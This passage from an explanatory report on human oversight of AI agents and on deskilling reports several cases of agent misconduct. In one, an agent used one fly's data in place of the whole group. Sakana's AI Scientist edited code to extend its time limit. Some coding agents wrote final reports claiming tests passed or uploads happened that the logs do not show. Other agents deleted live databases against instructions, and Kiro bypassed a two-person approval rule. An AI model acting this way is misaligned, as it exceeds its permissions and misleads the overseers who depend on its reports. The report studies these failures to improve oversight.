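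With good feedback, the worker notices every error that can be undone, has a check that catches every error, and knows the failure pattern. With poor feedback, the worker notices one in five of the errors that can be undone, has a check that catches half, and doesn't know the pattern:

| Kind of case | Outputs | Wrong AI outputs | Errors left with good feedback | Errors left with poor feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
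| Can be undone | 600 | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Cannot be undone, cheap to check | 240 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither, in the failure pattern | 40 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Neither, outside the pattern | 120 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 14 | 56 |

Both workers follow the same tree, but one is left with four times as many errors as the other. (The eight errors in the third row are the worker's own.)

Each question needs a different kind of feedback. Being able to undo an action helps only if someone finds the error in time, so the worker needs to know how long such errors go unnoticed. To judge whether an easy check is good enough, the worker has to find out which errors it missed. For example, comparing a payment with an invoice will never reveal that the invoice was fraudulent.

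The third question needs the most information, because the worker has to find out which kinds of case the AI gets right less often than the worker's own 80%. Even with 30 cases whose correct answers are known, an AI with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score anywhere from about 65% to 95%. An update to the AI might also change the answer before the worker has collected enough cases.

Without feedback, people using the tree drift towards accepting everything. When nobody discovers the errors, it seems safe to wait and correct them later. A check that never finds anything looks like a waste of time. And if nobody has identified any failure patterns, no case can match one, so the third question always leads to "accept". A more cautious organisation could reverse that default and have people do the work until the AI has a record on that kind of case. This would avoid some errors, but people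 would do a lot of work that the AI would have got right.

The tree also assumes that the worker decides before each action. But an AI agent may take a series of actions, including some that cannot be undone, before anyone sees a result.

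## What do AI agents hide from the people who supervise them?

Suppose that a biologist has filmed fruit flies while a small light went on and off. She wants to know whether they moved faster with the light on, and asks an AI agent to work it out from the tracking data. The agent's work goes through five stages, and she sees a different amount of each:

1. *Goal.* The biologist types her request and may limit which files and tools the agent can use. She sees all of this.
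2. *Interpretation.* A language model works out what she wants and fills in whatever she left out. She notices this only if the agent asks her a question.
3. *Plan.* The model breaks the goal into steps. Many products display the plan and some wait for approval, but the model can change it later.
4. *Actions.* Software connected to the model opens files, runs code or searches the web. The model reads each result and picks the next action. The biologist may see a fast-moving log, a series of requests for permission, or only a sign that the agent is busy.
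5. *Result.* She gets a table of speeds and a message, written by the model, about what the agent did.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research organisation Data & Society, distinguishes between delegating an action and delegating discretion. If the biologist tells a spreadsheet to average a column, she has chosen the method and the software only carries it out. If she asks an agent how fast the flies moved, the agent also chooses the method. To check its work, she has to know what it decided to do and whether other biologists would accept that.

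People leave many decisions to AI agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per user message on average, and sometimes more than 100. An AI model classified the decisions, so the percentages are approximate.

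### One fly in place of the group

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that used the fly task to test agents. The team expected an agent to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and off, and then average across the flies. One agent returned a tidy file with figures close enough to the right answer to pass. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". When the team went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

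The shortcut may not have needed much luck to pass. If the flies' speeds follow a bell curve and the test accepts any figure within half a standard deviation of the group's average, the speed of one fly picked at random would pass about 38% of the time. On five separate sets of flies, the same shortcut would pass every test less than 1% of the time. So the team could probably have exposed the shortcut without reading the agent's steps, by repeating the task on more data with known answers. Biologists can't run this check on new data if they don't already know the answer.

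Passi and Singh call the distance between what a user asks for and what an agent does the *goal-plan-execution gap*. Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan or when the agent carries out the plan. In the flies example, the goal was sound, but the agent skipped a step in carrying it out. Another example is the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

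To supervise an agent, in Passi and Singh's account, a person needs four things:

- *Knowledge* of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation* of its steps and assumptions as well as its results.
- *Control* over which tools, data and actions it may use.
- *Intervention*, meaning the ability to step in before an error does much harm.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Yet the products Passi and Singh observed mostly offered intervention and some control. They suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

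The laboratory cases come from one team that was looking for failures. The cases are good evidence that a shortcut can produce a convincing result, but not of how often this happens.

### Before, during and after the work

A user can try to prevent shortcuts by giving detailed instructions beforehand, which Passi and Singh call steering. The laboratory team disagreed about how detailed these should be. With a short request, the agent had to choose the method itself, and its wrong assumptions were easier to see. A long request included intermediate steps and helpful code, but Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the test. Ordinary users have a similar problem, because specifying every step is much of the work. They also have to foresee what could go wrong, and few would think to forbid an agent from using one fly in place of all the others.

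Monitoring the agent while it works requires less foresight, but the user has to recognise a problem quickly. In another of the team's tasks, an agent had to label each frame of a video by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked such work with a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong, without reading any code.

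But the same plot can fail to show another error Ryo described. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label can shift by one frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate, and the plot still looks plausible.

A shift of one frame produces a wrong label every time the leg lifts or lands. If each phase lasts ten frames, one label in ten is wrong. The phases keep their correct lengths, so a summary of how long the leg spends on the ground would still look normal. The error would matter most to someone studying exactly when the leg moves.

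Auditing an agent's work afterwards gives the user more time, but by then the agent may have done something irreversible. The user must also reconstruct work they took no part in.

### Working with wizards

In *On Working with Wizards* (One Useful Thing, 2025), Ethan Mollick compares newer AI systems to wizards because they produce impressive results by means their users cannot follow. Users of earlier chatbots corrected drafts and guided the next attempt. Increasingly, Mollick writes, the pattern is now "prompt, wait, and verify… if we can".

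Mollick gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, an academic paper that had taken him more than a year to write, and asked it to improve on the methods. In under ten minutes it produced a detailed critique and pointed out a small error involving two tables, which no reviewer had noticed. He could confirm the error, but not how the model had found it or whether it had really run all the analyses it described. In his words, "competence and opacity rise together". He worried that each time people hand over work like this, they lose a chance to develop the judgement they need to check it.

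He was an expert on all the work he tested and found no substantive errors in it, so his account is better evidence of what it is like to receive such work than of how often it is wrong. He advises people to become connoisseurs of the output rather than the process, and to use AI enough to sense when it fails. The fly case is a problem for this advice because a wrong process produced the right output.

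One reader of the essay replied that opacity is a design choice, because an agent works by repeatedly calling software tools and its designers can show users those calls. While watching Claude Code work, this reader has often caught it about to give up on a failing test and just summarise what it had finished. So a more competent agent does not have to be more opaque, but if it takes on longer tasks, users have more steps to read.

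### Logs that are too long to read

AI agents can produce a long log even when the question is simple. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh report that the agents exchanged 90 messages and the log ran to 7,230 words. Reading it would take about half an hour at an ordinary speed, possibly longer than finding the answer with a list of birthplaces and a map.

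Shorter or better-organised records do not necessarily solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they saw a wordy list of the agent's steps. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is similar to the result for explanations of single answers described earlier.

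Many users therefore look mainly at the message an agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of real programming sessions. The sessions were drawn from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of 5,851 sessions from open-source developers. The paper also cites *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

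A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical final report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out is not a fault in itself, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. But some reports described work that the log gave no evidence of. One stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files, not run them. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command.

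It is hard to say how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to match claims to actions when simple rules could not. The model had accepted 67% of the claims in 99 verdicts they checked by hand, but they accepted only 36%. These were the harder cases, so the true share for all claims may be quite different.

They also compared each report with the agent's original plan. Reports tended to match what the agent had done when it followed its plan, but when it departed from the plan, they tended to resemble the plan more than the actions. The comparison is crude because it sorted actions into only six broad types, and it does not show that the agents intended to deceive. If the pattern holds, though, reports are least informative when an agent has departed from its plan, which is when a supervisor most needs to know what happened.

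### What experienced users do

If people learned to supervise agents through use, experienced users should supervise them differently from beginners, and they do. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

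Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers' practices, 57% reported that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

This could be learning, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, as Anthropic points out. New users also start with settings that require approval, so some of the change may come from people finding the settings they prefer. Only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, while 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent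 in about 3% of turns.

Users can also correct an agent without interrupting it. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users objected to the agent's work in half of all turns, by correcting it, reporting a failure or interrupting. The two sets of users differ, but the contrast suggests that people make most of their corrections after the agent has stopped.

None of these figures includes the errors that people missed. To distinguish learning from complacency, we need the *catch rate*, the share of a system's wrong outputs that the person checking them recognizes as wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one for permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about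 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. That alone would not explain why they caught fewer commands later in a session, but those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

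The same announcement reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weaker evidence of complacency, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do not approve everything out of habit. A plan also gives them more to judge than a single command does.

### Does experience with agents help people catch errors?

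Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed a set of checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained an error that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

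Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The share of errors fixed rose with Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants with more experience of using agents did no better than the rest.

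An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one with a visible failure, people fixed the error in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from only six people.

In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks. They then saw how well their solutions had done, and fixed 51% in the later tasks. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. People seldom get such feedback at work.

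The evidence points more towards complacency than learning. Experienced users supervise agents differently, but the only one of these studies to compare their catch rate with other people's found no advantage.

### The range of failures

Errors in laboratory tasks are easy to put right, but agents also act on live databases, inboxes and bank cards. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases. They defined agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, which can overlap, across three stages: while the agent is working, once something has gone wrong, and over long periods of use. Four of the 12 correspond roughly to the four things that Passi and Singh think a supervisor needs:

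| What the user lacked | Kind of failure | Incidents | Incidents in which the agent took the lead | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The agent did more than the user thought they had asked for | 261 | 91 | OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought a dozen |
| Observation | The user could not see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 | Claude Cowork, while tidying a desktop, removed a folder with about 15 years of family photos |
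| Control | The user could not easily stop or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing |
| Intervention | The user saw the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 54 | A Cursor agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds |

In another 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later work or other people. For example, an agent made by Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw.

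Every kind of failure occurred even when people were involved at each step. Approval rules can fail too. Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts cover publicly reported incidents and do not measure how common each failure is. Such databases omit failures that nobody notices. For example, a published study that relied on one fly would be missing unless someone checked its method. Spectacular cases are also more likely to be reported. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, found that most mismatches between developers and agents led to extra work and lost trust rather than damage.

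In the logs they studied, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as those that delete whole folders, among about 356,000 actions. That is roughly one for every five sessions, which gives some idea of how often serious damage is possible, though most of the commands were probably what the user wanted. In the developer survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. An agent that asked only before running commands on a list of dangerous ones would interrupt far less often than one that asked before every action, and users might read its requests more carefully. But the list would probably not have made an agent ask before buying eggs.

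## Does working with AI weaken the ability to catch its mistakes?

People who work with an AI system may miss its mistakes because its answers sway them, even though they would have been right on their own. They may also have become worse at the work, so that they would be wrong even without the system. Switching the system off would fix the first problem but not the second.

Suppose that a person working alone would be right on a share *h* of the cases that the system gets wrong. After seeing the system's answer, the person is still right on a share *k* of those. Leaving aside the odd case in which a wrong answer helps someone find the right one,

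catch rate = *h* × *k*.

If *h* is 60% and *k* is 75%, the person catches 45% of the errors. Working with AI could lower *k* immediately, but it could affect *h* only by changing what people practise.

### Errors people miss while the AI is helping

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters. The judgements covered 3,957 questions like those that come up when people oversee AI, such as whether a chatbot was lying or whether an agent's plan was dangerous. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

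Some groups worked alone. Others had help from Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which listed up to three possible answers in random order with a short reason for each. Others had help from Google's Gemini, which split each question into parts and filled in the parts it was confident about.

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups were right 36.7% of the time when working alone but only 20.6% of the time with Sonnet's help. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% alone to 21.8% with Gemini's help. This puts *k* at about 0.56 with Sonnet and 0.60 with Gemini, so groups using AI missed about two in five of the errors they would otherwise have caught.

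Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% for groups working alone, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini. The help made people right more often on questions that the model also got right, which offset most or all of the loss. For Sonnet, the sums are:

| Sonnet's own answer | Share of questions | Change in group accuracy with its help | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 34.7% | −16.1 points | −5.6 points |
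| Right | 65.3% | +7.3 points | +4.8 points |
| All questions | 100% | | −0.8 points |

With Gemini, the groups lost about 5.3 points and gained about 7.3.

An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that Sonnet's help made almost no difference. But a human check on an AI system is only useful when the person is right and the system is wrong. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided group would have reached 78.0%. If the group had Sonnet's help, the same person could have reached only about 72%. (Nobody has this ability. Shi and colleagues tried many automatic ways of choosing between the two answers, and on average even the best ones did slightly worse than simply using the better source.)

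The loss matters most where a missed error is dangerous. In one set of detailed agent plans, groups working alone missed 10.3% of the unsafe plans, compared with 18.8% with Sonnet's help and 15.1% with Gemini's.

The raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred or how confident it was, so they weren't simply choosing the answer at the top of a list. Yet when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about lying, which is worse than choosing at random. Sonnet may have given more convincing reasons for the answer it preferred, or people may have found the same mistakes tempting. Gemini left people little to decide on some questions, filling in 96% of the parts on a set about world cultures.

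This comparison is observational. The conditions ran as separate studies, and the records do not show that people were randomly assigned to them, so the groups may have differed in other ways. "Wrong" refers to the models' answers in a separate test, not to the suggestions that raters saw. In that test the models could search the web for two of the eight question sets, while the assistants could not, so some suggestions may have been worse than the tested answers.

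However, randomised experiments support the same conclusion. In the exercise study described earlier, people who received wrong advice from an AI chose correctly about half as often as people who had no AI. In both studies, the people who had help might have caught as many errors as anyone else if they had worked alone the next day.

### Lost skill or a missing tool

To find out whether people have become less able, researchers have to test them without the AI and compare them with someone. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, defines two measures for this. The *epistemic transfer effect* compares people who practised with AI with people who spent the time on something else. Both groups later judge new cases without AI:

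transfer effect = later accuracy after practice with AI − later accuracy after the other activity.

The *tool-removal cost* is the difference that the tool makes now, among people who have had the same practice:

tool-removal cost = accuracy now with the tool − accuracy now without it.

The tool-removal cost does not measure lost skill. Most people take longer to divide large numbers without a calculator, even if they never got worse at long division.

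Trattner gives an invented example. Some time after practice, people working on new cases on their own are right 70% of the time, whether they practised with AI or without it. People who did not practise are right 60% of the time. Having the tool available adds 20 points. An employer who saw accuracy drop by 20 points during an outage might conclude that staff who had practised with AI had lost their skills. But those staff would have learned as much as they would have from ordinary practice, and would be 10 points more accurate than without any practice.

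Most experiments compare people who used AI with people who did the same work without it, so a negative result means that the AI users learned less than they could have, not that they got worse. Trattner also recommends waiting, for example one or two weeks, before the later test, because temporary effects may raise or lower performance straight after practice. Few of the experiments include such a delay.

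### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors in code, reading code and explaining the ideas behind the library.

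The programmers who had used AI scored about four points lower on average, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference (*p* = 0.01). They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer most needs to check AI-written code. The original analysis plan did not include this breakdown, but a plausible explanation is that programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which gave them more practice.

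The results also varied with how people used the assistant. Twelve people relied on it to write or repair their code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code scored lowest and were also the slowest, so handing over the work did not save them time.

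People chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning from the start. Some groups had only two or three members. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, so it is unclear how long the difference would last.

Keeping a comparison group from using AI can be difficult. In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions reduced this only to about 25%, so they switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Any online study that only asks people not to use AI risks including AI users in its comparison group.

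### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant for the fraction problems already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone:

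| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This rule excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more people with weak skills stayed in the AI group. In the next experiment, the researchers solved this problem by testing people before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to six points but remained statistically significant.

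Participants knew their pay did not depend on how many questions they got right, so a skipped question suggests that they gave up. In the larger fractions experiment, people who had used AI skipped slightly more questions, but the difference was not significant. Of the questions they attempted, they got about 79% right, compared with 83% for the others. So giving up more often seems to explain only part of the gap.

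As in the programming study, results varied with how people said they had used the AI. People who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the fraction problems, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had access to AI but reported not using it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had access, although both groups had done the same work. Those who ignored the AI were therefore probably more able or more motivated, even though the test beforehand showed no significant difference. The same may be true of those who asked for hints.

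The sessions took about 15 minutes, and the test came straight afterwards. A person who has just had answers on demand may be annoyed at going back to working out fractions, and may feel different the next morning. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

### Slower but as accurate

The effect was weaker in Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 people put six objects in order using a set of clues. Everyone first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, some people could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one object at a time, for a small deduction from their bonus. Then everyone worked alone again.

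All three groups (no AI, cheap AI and more expensive AI) placed more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the beginning, and their final accuracy did not differ. But after the same amount of practice time, people who had been able to use the cheap AI were less fluent than the others. They took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had no AI and 87 for those who had the expensive one.

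About 40% of the people with access never asked for help. Those who did ask were slower or less accurate afterwards than people who had worked without help throughout, but people chose whether to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved slightly more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. This fits the idea that help does less harm after a person has tried the problem, though the researchers did not assign anyone to think for longer.

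### Doctors before and after AI

The experiments so far concern people learning or practising a task over a short time. Deskilling is the loss of an ability a person once had because a tool now does the work. To measure it, researchers instead need to compare the same people, or at least the same workplace, before and after AI was introduced.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

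Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after several centres introduced it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth.

Deskilling would produce this result, but the centres may have changed in other ways. For example, doctors might have had different patients or heavier workloads in the later period. There was no comparison with centres that had not adopted AI. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, not an established effect.

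A more recent trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more:

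| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. With differences between patients adjusted for, neither group performed significantly better or worse after they stopped using AI than before they started.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp ran from 0.76 to 1.12 times the original odds. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as much as in the earlier study. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could not show whether doctors had become worse at noticing those. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came on average about 17 months after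 the first, so ordinary practice in between might have made up for a small loss of skill.

The Norwegian study has the better design because its doctors worked both with and without AI in a planned order. But it included only 13 doctors and no group that went without AI throughout, so it can't rule out a loss of skill large enough to matter to patients.

Doctors also need to be able to find adenomas unaided to catch one kind of AI error, in which the system fails to mark an adenoma.

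### When help leaves people as good or better

Karny and colleagues (2024) studied people making a series of decisions in a changing situation. According to Trattner, AI improved their performance while they had it, but afterwards the researchers detected neither a loss of skill nor a lasting benefit. Gaining no skill from the help is a milder result than losing skill, though the study does not rule out a loss.

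Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-service staff whose AI assistant sometimes went down. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that during these outages, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If they had mainly become dependent on it, they should have been slower. Staff may also have become faster simply by spending more time in the job, and speed does not show whether their answers were right. Still, the evidence comes from real work over a longer period than a laboratory session.

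Research on guided tutoring provides stronger evidence that the design of the help matters. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher, and their exam scores showed no detectable deficit.

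The researchers decided which version each student got, so this difference cannot come from keener students choosing to ask for hints. The trial could have missed a small loss from hints, so it does not prove they are harmless. But practising with AI clearly does not have to cause the harm that the ordinary version did.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) even found that AI improved later performance. In their experiment with 211 people, also described by Fan, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they lost access. People chose how to use the assistant, so the overall benefit is better established than the reason for it.

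Experience may also affect who benefits. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers did not do better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that AI helped some juniors learn faster but took the place of learning for others. Looking only at the average effect could therefore miss juniors who need attention.

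### What happens over months and years

If a few minutes with AI can make people slower or less willing to try, years of it might do more damage, though people might also learn to use it better. There is less evidence on long-term use, and most of it is harder to interpret.

Fan reports that in a randomised study by Barcaui (2025), 120 people studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. In Trattner's terms, this is a negative transfer effect compared with ordinary study, and it lasted long enough to rule out a passing reluctance to work alone.

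Strömberg and colleagues (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. According to Trattner's summary, students' homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. Students started using AI at different times, and the analysis relies on the assumption that early and late adopters would have developed similarly without it. This may not be true if students turned to AI because they were starting to struggle.

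Yao studied 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. The site's records did not show who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with more of these signs improved slightly less. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 6% smaller than average.

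This did not hold for users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. In one of the contests, newer competitors whose practice had shifted further towards these signs tended to be on teams with *higher* scores, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, select people who use it to practise better and screen out those who let it practise for them. But someone who solves problems at the first attempt may just be good at programming, so it is hard to know how much of this result has to do with AI use.

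### Doing the work and judging the AI

Nearly all of these studies tested whether people could still do a task (solve fractions, find polyps, draft patents), not whether they could tell when an AI system was wrong. In the experiments with fractions and logic puzzles, the assistant gave correct answers by design, so people had no mistakes to catch and no chance to learn where it might fail.

The ability to do a task still matters for judging an AI's work on it, because people who check an answer by working it out themselves cannot expect to catch more errors than their skill allows. In the opening section's example, a worker who is right on 80% of the unusual cases raises overall accuracy by two percentage points by taking them over from the AI. If the worker's accuracy on these cases falls to 74%, the gain is only 1.4 points. At 60%, which is the AI's own accuracy on them, there is no gain,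 even if the worker still knows exactly which cases the AI tends to get wrong. Knowing the AI's failure patterns becomes less useful as people get worse at the work, unless they can pass the difficult cases to someone else.

Some checks depend less on being able to do the task yourself. A programmer can run a test written by a colleague, and someone reading a summary can compare it with the original document. People who have become slower at writing code or summaries might still do these checks well, so we can't use the results for fractions or polyps to predict how much worse people would become at every kind of checking.

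Research on fact-checking comes closer, because the task is to judge whether something is true. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026), which Trattner describes, talking to an AI helped people judge news items. Their unaided accuracy before each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so people may have become tired of the task.

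Trattner also reports on an experiment in which 552 Americans practised judging health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict at once, a second saw the evidence and had to make their own judgement before the verdict appeared, and a third practised with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them returned and judged 16 new claims without AI. People who had judged first did slightly worse than those who had seen the verdict at once (*p* = 0.052), but the result was too uncertain to show either that one version was better or that the two were equally good. As in the fraction experiments, the AI's verdicts were always correct, so people could practise judging claims but not judging the AI.

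Of these tests, the programming quiz comes closest to measuring evaluative skill, because anyone who supervises a programming agent has to find errors in code. But the participants looked for errors in quiz questions, without an assistant's confident explanation in front of them and without having to decide whether its work was worth checking. Their scores therefore provide some evidence about *h* but none about *k*.

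Modest losses in *h* and *k* could combine into a large one. Suppose that *h* falls by a fifth, as detection did in the colonoscopy centres, and that *k* is 0.56, as it was for the groups with Sonnet's help. The catch rate would be 0.8 × 0.56, or about 45% of what the same people would once have achieved alone. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, and none of the studies measured both effects in the same workers. But the full loss would not show up in a test of unaided skill, which measures only *h*, or in a same-day comparison of people's work with and without the AI's help, which measures only *k*.

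## When does reliance on AI become a risk for a whole workforce?

An accountant who has forgotten how to do a task can ask a colleague, unless the colleagues have forgotten too. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

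Workforce dependence also means that nobody can tell whether the AI does the work well. These accountants might still have noticed if the system had made mistakes in their books.

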